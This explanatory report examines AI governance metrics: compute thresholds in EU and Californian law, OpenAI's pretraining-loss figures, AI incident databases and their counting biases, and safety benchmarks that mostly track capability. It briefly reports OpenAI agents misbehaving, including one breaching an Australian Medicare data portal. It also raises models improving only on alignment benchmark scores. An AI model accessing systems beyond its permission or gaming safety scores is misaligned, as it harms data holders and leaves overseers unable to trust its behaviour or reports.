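The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which models their strictest AI rules apply to:

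| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Training it names as counting | Pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | The model counts as a "frontier model" |
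| Status | Duties apply since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

The European list is in the Act's preamble, and the Californian one comes from Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training after the original run. Epoch AI's database records it in a separate column, so someone who checks only the main column could wrongly conclude that a model is below a legal threshold.

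In Europe, a developer can argue that its model is safe enough to escape the presumption, and the European Commission can place a model in the category even if its training used less compute. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above the threshold. The National Law Review explains that the heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including that of affiliated companies. But every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

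California's definition may soon change. The Department of Technology has to recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's frontier AI law with those passed in New York and Illinois.

### Whether compute is a good first filter

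Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best available way to pick out models for closer inspection. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can test the model's abilities only later. Outsiders can check the developer's reported compute against its chips and bills, and a high threshold doesn't affect small developers. Heim and Koessler think compute is too crude a measure to determine which safety measures a model needs.

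The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists similar criteria that the yearly review must consider, including whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether other people can verify this.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the link between compute and risk is weak and keeps changing. Better data, distillation and more reasoning at the time of use improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, points to small models that beat much larger ones from a year or so earlier. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on over four times as many tokens, so by the formula above it used about a fifth as much training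 compute.

One reply is that laws can adjust the threshold or use several. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Hooker also recommends thresholds that change over time and are combined with other measures of risk, so the two sides disagree less than they first appear to.

Calling compute a first filter, though, answers the objection only for harmless models that cross the threshold, since an evaluation can clear them and only some effort is wasted. The rule never triggers an evaluation of a dangerous model that stays below the threshold.

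Anthropic's disclosure makes the second kind of error look more likely. Some of the models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP set new records for capability. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so California's broader count wouldn't change the result. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of its other models, but SB 53 wouldn't require a transparency report for these. Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover a model that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic said that many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶ FLOP but didn't publish individual figures, so it isn't clear how many exceed the European threshold.

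Compute still has some use as a filter despite the disclosure, because a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP excludes almost all AI models. But as training methods improve, a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models each year, and lowering it brings in more models that need no attention.

### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. By 2030 it projected 235, with a low of 61 and a high of 528, depending mostly on how much companies invest and how many can afford the largest runs. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the European threshold of 10²⁵.

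Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they leave out the models it omits. The database includes a model if it has more than 1,000 citations, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, achieved a record result or is historically important. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

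The gap should be much smaller near the legal thresholds. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100 chips costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, so practically any larger model qualifies on cost alone. But developers can still keep a model secret or publish too little for anyone to estimate its compute.

Even among the models trained with the most compute, the count depends on what is treated as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a single model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A regulator might count both, as well as versions that other companies have modified. Kumar and Manning list reasons the legal count could instead be lower. For example, European law doesn't apply to a model available only in China, and it may not cover image and video generators.

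Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected a steady 14 to 16 new models a year to meet it. Regulators would have a predictable workload, but a model could drop out of the category because a competitor trained a bigger one, even though its own risks hadn't changed.

### H100-equivalents

Governments and analysts also want to know how much computing power a company or country has. Because chips differ in speed, they often express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP a year, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

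The number of H100s a chip counts as depends on which peak speed the analyst uses. Older Nvidia chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but Nesov notes that the newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. A Rubin chip therefore counts as 2.2 times as many H100s in 8-bit terms as in 16-bit terms. Peak speed also doesn't reflect memory or the connections between chips. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, but Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it because its connections are slower.

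H100-equivalents measure computing capacity but not how companies use it. A company might use most of its chips to answer customers' questions and have few left for training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company now reports, which would help fill that gap if its rivals reported it too.

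### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The amount of training compute also doesn't show how well a developer used it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by pretraining loss instead, and published OpenAI's own figures.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "chocolate". If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, the loss over N tokens is

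L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when a model predicts better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

The test text is a small, fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI keeps out of the training data. The loss therefore measures how well a model predicts one company's software. Adding more code to the training data might lower the loss without making the model better at anything else.

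*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by Cotra and Denain at METR (2026), fits two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range as four to ten times and says that measures of the models' capabilities didn't accelerate to the same extent. The finding is therefore about pretraining and doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast as before.

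The speed-up could also be partly a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the first line understates the normal rate of progress and the second is too steep to continue for long.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If a passage has a total loss of 90 and a model splits it into 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If a later model predicts the passage equally well but splits it into 90 tokens, the average is 1.00. An uncorrected change like this would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later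 acceleration.

The largest gap between loss and ability comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

This matters because Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, with each company stopping at a certain loss until its methods for understanding and monitoring its models reach a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. For example, companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

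Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress could continue under a cap on loss. Among open models that reason before answering, capability at a given loss rose about half as fast as capability for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading closed models, such a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web pages, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's choice of test text.

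Equal falls in loss may not be equally important either. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of name, so the loss can't reach zero. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki acknowledges nobody knows the minimum. If the minimum is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same step removes only 13%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI can't tell from the loss which abilities those will be.

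Raschka would still like to see the chart plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. That would help show how much of the fall in 2026 came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

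## Incident counts, rates and shares

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up about 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. The database counts events that its editors accept as harm or near-harm involving an AI system. The increase does not necessarily mean that AI became 55% more dangerous, because the total depends on which events come to the editors' attention and on what they treat as a single event.

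### Three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Human editors decide whether to accept it and which reports describe the same incident. The database includes near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports totals of 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents by about May 2026. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, so a year's total could change noticeably if a few people became more or less active.

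The rules for accepting reports also change. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* refers to "a growing rule set". In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the database, calls it the world's standard measure of real-world AI harms and says that the editors still constantly refine their criteria.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor works automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

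1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, hazards, which plausibly could have, and unrelated events.
3. The models also classify each article separately. If most of an event's articles point to a different label, the event gets that label.
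4. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar existing entries and decides whether to merge it with one of them.

Stanford HAI reports that the OECD monitor's incident count peaked at 435 in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326 a month. The OECD's page gives the average as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and about 30 in another. Only the lower figure is close to Stanford's average. By about May 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so the combined total of 14,530 includes thousands of events that caused no harm.

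The third database, AIAAIC, is curated by hand. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. One 2024 entry is about how Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly. On 5 May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AIID had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on all three databases, which gives a rough idea of their relative sizes:

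| Database | Who selects the entries | What qualifies | Entries in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Human editors | Harm and near-harm | 1,200 |
| AIAAIC | Human editors | Incidents and controversies | 1,478 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | Incidents and hazards | 7,027 |

### One event, several entries or none

Suppose a teenager dies by suicide in March after months of conversations with a chatbot. A local newspaper reports the death that month, the parents sue in June, and a magazine discusses the case in October in an article about chatbots and mental health.

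If someone submits these articles to the AIID, its editors will normally file them under one incident. AIAAIC would probably also have one entry, if its editors pick up the story. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. The death, the lawsuit and the magazine article could therefore produce three entries, unless the merging step combines them. If the parents never learn about the conversations, or never talk to a journalist, the death will probably not appear in any of the databases.

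Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID and the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They then looked for individual cases among the matching entries:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in those entries | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries, AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in those entries | 2 | 6 |

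OECD entries rose almost tenfold, but individual cases rose only from one to three. Most of the other entries were duplicates or articles about the problem in general.

The AIID's 12 entries for 2025 also included three safety tests and three broader stories, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Leaving out the tests and broader stories reduces the count to 6. Because a single entry like the OpenAI story can represent thousands of conversations, Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated that the 12 entries involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

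Repeated failures also complicate incident counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists whether a repeated failure is a new incident as an unsettled question. The AIID's answer, in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), was to file repeats as "variants" of the first case. If a face recognition system at a checkpoint misidentifies a thousand people, that counts as one incident with a thousand variants.

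Each entry in the AI Incident Database adds one to the total, but entries vary a lot in size. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Tesla's driver assistance software. One entry is about a car that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, while another covers a US government investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

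Some events are also hard to assign to a year. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. The AIID treats the scandal as one incident, but Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and that the harm to the families had no clear end.

### Late reports and revised years

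A count for a recent year is usually incomplete, because journalists may report an event months after it happens and editors need time to process submissions. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which charts yearly totals from the AI Incident Database, warns that the database keeps adding incidents to past years.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) first reported the figure of 233 incidents for 2024, a 56.4% increase over 2023. The 2026 edition repeats the figure, so it may come from an old copy of the database. If the database's editors had since added 25 incidents to 2024, that year's total would be 258, and the rise to 362 would be 40% instead of 55%.

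The 40% figure isn't necessarily better, though. The 2025 total will also grow, so comparing it with a 2024 total that has had an extra year to collect reports understates the increase. Comparing totals taken the same length of time after each year ended is fairer, and the AI Index may have done this by accident. But this comparison works only if reports arrive as quickly as they did a year earlier.

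The OECD monitor's data also has a break in November 2024, when the monitor switched from older machine learning methods to language models. The OECD is reclassifying earlier entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a trend line that crosses that date may partly reflect the change of method.

Even the description of a series can change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) described the AIID's totals as cases of "ethical misuse of AI". The 2026 version describes them as cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, which would include a self-driving car's error even if no one misused the car.

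### What could explain the rise

Mengesha and colleagues point out that any raw count mixes three things, which can be written as

N = E × h × r

where N is the number of recorded incidents, E is exposure (the amount of AI use during which incidents could have happened), h is the number of harmful events per unit of use, and r is the share of those events that end up in the database. The rise from 233 to 362 means that the product of the three grew by a factor of 1.55. Many combinations fit:

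| Change in use | Change in the share recorded | Implied change in harm per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55% rise |
| Doubled | None | 22% fall |
| Tripled | None | 48% fall |
| Doubled | Up by a quarter | 38% fall |
| Doubled | Halved | 55% rise |

In the second row, 1.55/2 = 0.78, a 22% fall. Doubling is a plausible guess for chatbots, since ChatGPT alone grew from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December. But the AIID also covers cars, face recognition and many other systems, whose use probably grew at very different rates.

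Changes in the share recorded are even harder to estimate. A harmful event becomes an entry only if the harm is detectable, someone recognises that AI was involved, a record survives, somebody reports it, the database picks up the report, and the event fits the database's definition. If half of the events reaching each of these six stages passed it, the database would record 1.6% of all harmful events. If the pass rate at every stage increased from 50% to 54%, the count would rise by 59% with no more harm occurring. More press attention, more active contributors and wider criteria could each contribute to such a change.

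The share of incidents that get recorded may also have fallen. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may lose interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine. They suspect that growing underreporting is by far the stronger effect. If so, harm rose faster than the incident count.

### Choosing a denominator

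Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that self-driving cars are the one area of AI where the problem is largely solved. Companies have to report crashes, and regulators can find out how many miles the cars have driven, so they can compare crashes per million miles between companies and over time. By contrast, nobody knows how many deepfakes people make or see.

Even good records don't settle what to divide by. Santoro describes three options for AI in hospitals. Imagine a hospital where AI plays some part in the care of 1,000 patients. It produces 300,000 outputs, such as risk scores, and doctors respond to 5,000 of them. If 10 patients come to harm, the rate is

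- 1% per patient
- 0.2% per decision that AI assisted
- 0.003% per output

If a hospital installed software that produced twice as many background risk scores, the last rate would halve without any patient being safer. The rate per patient avoids this problem, but it counts a case where AI contributed trivially the same as one where it drove the diagnosis. None of the three rates shows whether AI caused the harm, which would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors didn't use it.

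### An estimate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure for American conversations about suicide and self-harm. The databases had far too few cases, so they built an estimate from other figures:

1. From ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly US chatbot users rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
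2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to all chatbots.
3. They also used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often ChatGPT responded badly to such conversations. Their figures were 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

This gave the following totals:

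| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad responses grew by a factor of 1.7 while the number of conversations tripled, so the rate per conversation fell by almost half. Mengesha and colleagues label this combination "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each use is less harmful. After allowing for rough uncertainty in each estimate, they give that label a 59% probability. They give a 10% probability that both use and harm per use were rising, and treat the remaining 32% as inconclusive.

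The fall in the rate comes entirely from the third step, so it isn't independent evidence that chatbots became safer. The researchers assumed that OpenAI's results held for every chatbot and multiplied them by the number of conversations. OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may also respond very differently from ChatGPT.

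Still, the calculation shows how total harm can grow while a product improves. It also shows that judgments about chatbots and suicide require data from the companies, since the databases contained only a few individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report failed attempts.

### Incidents compared with use

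Trout and colleagues looked for a broader measure, an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They built one index of incidents and one of use, and set both to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series. One counts incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database (AIID), one counts lawsuits, and the other two cover OpenAI and Anthropic, using figures such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines the numbers of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, with double weight given to the spending.

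By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use were 19.6% of their 2023 level. Removing any one series left the result between 11% and 31%. Of the 45 versions with one or two series removed, 44 showed a clear fall.

The exception is the version that excludes the AIID and the lawsuits. It relies on the companies' own figures and shows a sharp rise, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to missing data for 2023. But in their only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 between 2024 and 2025 and messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of the first to the second fell by only about 12%, compared with 80% over two years in the main result.

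Public databases may be unable to keep up because the number of journalists and volunteers who document AI failures can't grow nineteenfold in two years, as AI use can. The AIID series roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of recorded incidents to spending would fall steeply even if the models hadn't become any safer.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They call the incident index's validity "weak" because it counts prevented misuse and legal claims that may fail alongside actual harm. Models that reason at length process far more text for the same task, which inflates measured exposure. The researchers also have only three yearly data points, and businesses have little reason to publicise their own failures. Their conclusion that use is growing much faster than recorded incidents is well supported, but their suggestion that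 AI is becoming more reliable per use is much less certain.

A falling rate can also hide more severe incidents. The same report warns that the most serious incidents seem to be getting worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer might prefer a hundred refund disputes to one such death, but an incident count gives the disputes a hundred times the weight of the death.

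### Using AI to rate severity

Weighting incidents by severity would help, but each incident has to be rated first. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's incidents by the severity of the harm, its cause, the type of risk and the risk level under the EU's AI Act. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small check of this method. Two experts independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on a final answer for each. The researchers compared these answers with those of eight models.

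For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, the researchers used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one rater chose level i while the other chose level j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. A disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

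The two experts read the same reports, but their agreement scores were only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. A chart of "severe incidents" will therefore depend heavily on which person or model rated them.

Several models agreed with the experts' final answers on severity at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, which is a fairly low bar. The two levels of agreement also aren't quite comparable, because the experts reached their final answers after discussion, which probably made those answers more consistent than either expert's first attempt.

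Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With those instructions, Opus reached the human level on all five sets of categories. But the researchers developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for other incidents. For three of the sets, changing the answer on one incident moves the share of matching answers by 10 percentage points. MIT plans a larger study that sets some incidents aside for testing.

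The check also doesn't cover whether an event belongs in a database or duplicates another entry. The OECD monitor leaves both decisions to language models.

### What companies disclose

AI companies know about many failures that never make the news. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect detailed data about incidents, but outsiders can't analyse it unless developers share it.

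By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In another case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). A count of June's incidents based on what the government knew in July would have left out the breach.

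The 19 cases are a minimum for OpenAI and can't show whether its agents behave worse than those of a company that publishes nothing. Suppose the agents of two companies each misbehave 100 times in a year. The first company detects 60 cases and publishes them all. The second detects 20 and publishes none, but journalists find out about three. The public record then contains 60 cases for the first company and three for the second, although their agents misbehaved equally often.

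Better monitoring can also make an improvement look like a decline. If the first company's agents misbehave only 80 times the next year, but its monitoring now catches 90% of cases, it will publish a count of 72. That is 20% more than the year before, even though misbehaviour fell by 20%. Trout and colleagues describe the same bias in reports of banned accounts and removed content, where companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

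A single administrative decision can have an even larger effect. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a feature that made shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable and removed the existing links in bulk. The removals made up more than 80% of the moderation actions OpenAI reported taking on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues left them out so that one feature change would not dominate the count.

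Companies also have legal reasons to stay silent about AI failures. McGregor explains that people who sue a company may be able to obtain its internal records, so a careful account of what went wrong could help them win. The companies that understand AI failures best are therefore often reluctant to write them down. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report certain serious incidents to authorities, but neither requires anyone to publish the reports.

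Company rankings based on news reports have a different bias. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that US-listed companies disclose to investors. It found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any of those companies except Alphabet, Google's owner. It warns that databases built on news reports overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries. OpenAI has more chatbot users than any other company, so it would probably rank near the top even if its products were safer than average.

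### Shares with a hidden denominator

Shares are easy to misread for a similar reason. If self-driving cars' share of all AI incidents falls from 20% to 10%, a reader who sees only the share can't tell whether the cars had fewer crashes or the number of deepfake incidents rose sharply.

Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) found in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* that the share of Arena battles involving Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4% between June and August 2024. This could easily look like a collapse in Claude's popularity or quality.

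Arena released the records of all 106,134 battles, which let the researchers compare Claude's results against the same opponents over time. Against the 21 opponents present both early and late in the period, with the mix of Claude models held constant, Claude's win rate changed by −0.01 percentage points (margin of error about ±4 points). The number of battles per day stayed about the same, but Arena changed which models it showed to voters, and 14 new models accounted for 57% of the later battles.

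The result depends somewhat on the adjustment. When the researchers held only the opponents constant, Claude's win rate rose by 2.5 points, though that could still be due to chance. Either way, the halved share was not caused by voters liking Claude less.

For many other indexes, the publisher releases only the ratio. One example is the OECD's relative AI hiring index, based on data from LinkedIn, which compares the growth in hiring of people with AI skills to the growth in all hiring. Researchers might want to use it to test whether AI hiring costs other people their jobs. In symbols, the index is

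R = Δlog h − Δlog H

where h is the number of AI-skilled hires, H is the number of all hires, and Δlog is approximately the percentage change. Bertamini and colleagues split the growth in AI hiring into a part that moves with total hiring and a remainder u, and let employment growth g depend on that remainder:

- Δlog h = γ Δlog H + u
- g = δu + η

The number γ describes how strongly AI hiring follows total hiring, and η stands for everything else that affects employment. The researchers want to know δ, the effect of AI hiring on employment. But a regression of employment growth on the published index gives

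β = [(γ − 1) Cov(Δlog H, g) + δ Var(u) + Cov(u, η)] / Var(R)

where Var is the variance of a quantity and Cov measures how far two quantities move together. The first term reflects the business cycle, the second contains the effect of interest, and the third comes from shocks that affect both AI hiring and employment, such as a recession in the technology industry.

The paper's main proposition is that for every possible pair of δ and β, some values of γ and Cov(u, η) make the equation true. So the regression result is compatible with an effect of any size in either direction, including none. More data doesn't help, and neither do the usual statistical controls for differences between countries and years.

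In the researchers' main test, which covers 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024, a typical rise in the index went with employment growth that was 0.47 percentage points lower. All three of these invented explanations fit that number:

| True effect of AI hiring | Business cycle term | Effect term | Shared shocks term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.47 | 0 | 0 | −0.47 |
| Costs jobs | 0 | −0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
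| Creates jobs | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.17 | −0.47 |

If the OECD also published total hiring, researchers could calculate γ and u and remove the business cycle term completely. The shared shocks would remain, and the answer could even end up further from the truth. Suppose AI hiring has no effect, the business cycle adds 0.4 to the result and shared shocks subtract 0.5. The index alone gives −0.1, which is nearly right because the two errors almost cancel out. Removing the first error leaves roughly −0.5. (The exact figure would differ, because the calculation also changes the scale.)

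Bertamini and colleagues still want publishers to release both counts. An estimate that is close to the truth because two unknown errors happen to cancel is no use to anyone who can't see the errors. Publishing the total would at least let researchers measure one of them. For Arena, they ask for the number of battles for each family of models, a list of the models eligible in each period, and the rules for pairing them.

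The −0.47 is also statistically weak evidence. Two or three small or volatile countries account for most of it, and the test could reliably detect only effects at least 1.8 times as large. In a second dataset that runs to 2025, the association disappears without the data from 2021, when the European employment survey was redesigned.

The researchers also had two copies of the hiring index, downloaded at different times. Across the 208 combinations of country and year that appear in both, the correlation between the copies was only 0.45. In at least 81 cases, the value was positive in one copy but not in the other. The researchers found no public notice explaining what had changed.

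## From a metric to a judgment about safety

Suppose a company reports that its new model refused all 520 harmful requests in a standard test, while a rival's model complied with five. The company concludes that its model is safer than the rival's and safe enough to release. Both scores may be accurate, but the conclusion also depends on four premises:

1. The score tracks the hazard, so models that do better on the test cause less harm.
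2. The test resembles use, so a model that refuses in the test also refuses when customers or criminals ask.
3. The testers produced both numbers in the same way.
4. No failures in 520 requests is enough evidence, given how much harm a failure could do.

Someone who argues that a model is too dangerous to release, for example because it did very well on a biology test, needs similar premises.

### Safety scores that mostly track ability

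In 2024, many of the benchmarks that developers presented as measures of safety mostly measured general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score per model. They set the weights with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability, with higher scores meaning safer:

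| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

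The ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA looked much like two more capability tests. A developer could raise its score on either by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy.

The correlation between safety scores and capability can differ even between two halves of one benchmark. BBQ, which tests for social bias, has some questions that lack the information needed to answer them and others that supply it. The correlation was −0.37 for scores on the first kind and 0.77 for scores on the second. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind had reported scores on the second kind as a safety metric.

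A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, their users are safer. But the score then adds little to what a capability index already shows, and it can't show that the developer did any work on safety. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would also correlate poorly with capability. The models behind these figures are now more than two years old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

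Training can also make a score a less reliable guide to the hazard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. Outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved the model's behaviour in general or only its scores on those benchmarks.

Safety grades for whole companies measure the hazard even less directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives AI companies letter grades, based largely on the companies' published documents and survey answers. A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy, even if its models behave the same. The grades are reasonable evidence of how openly a company manages risk, but weak evidence of how much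 harm its products do.

### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

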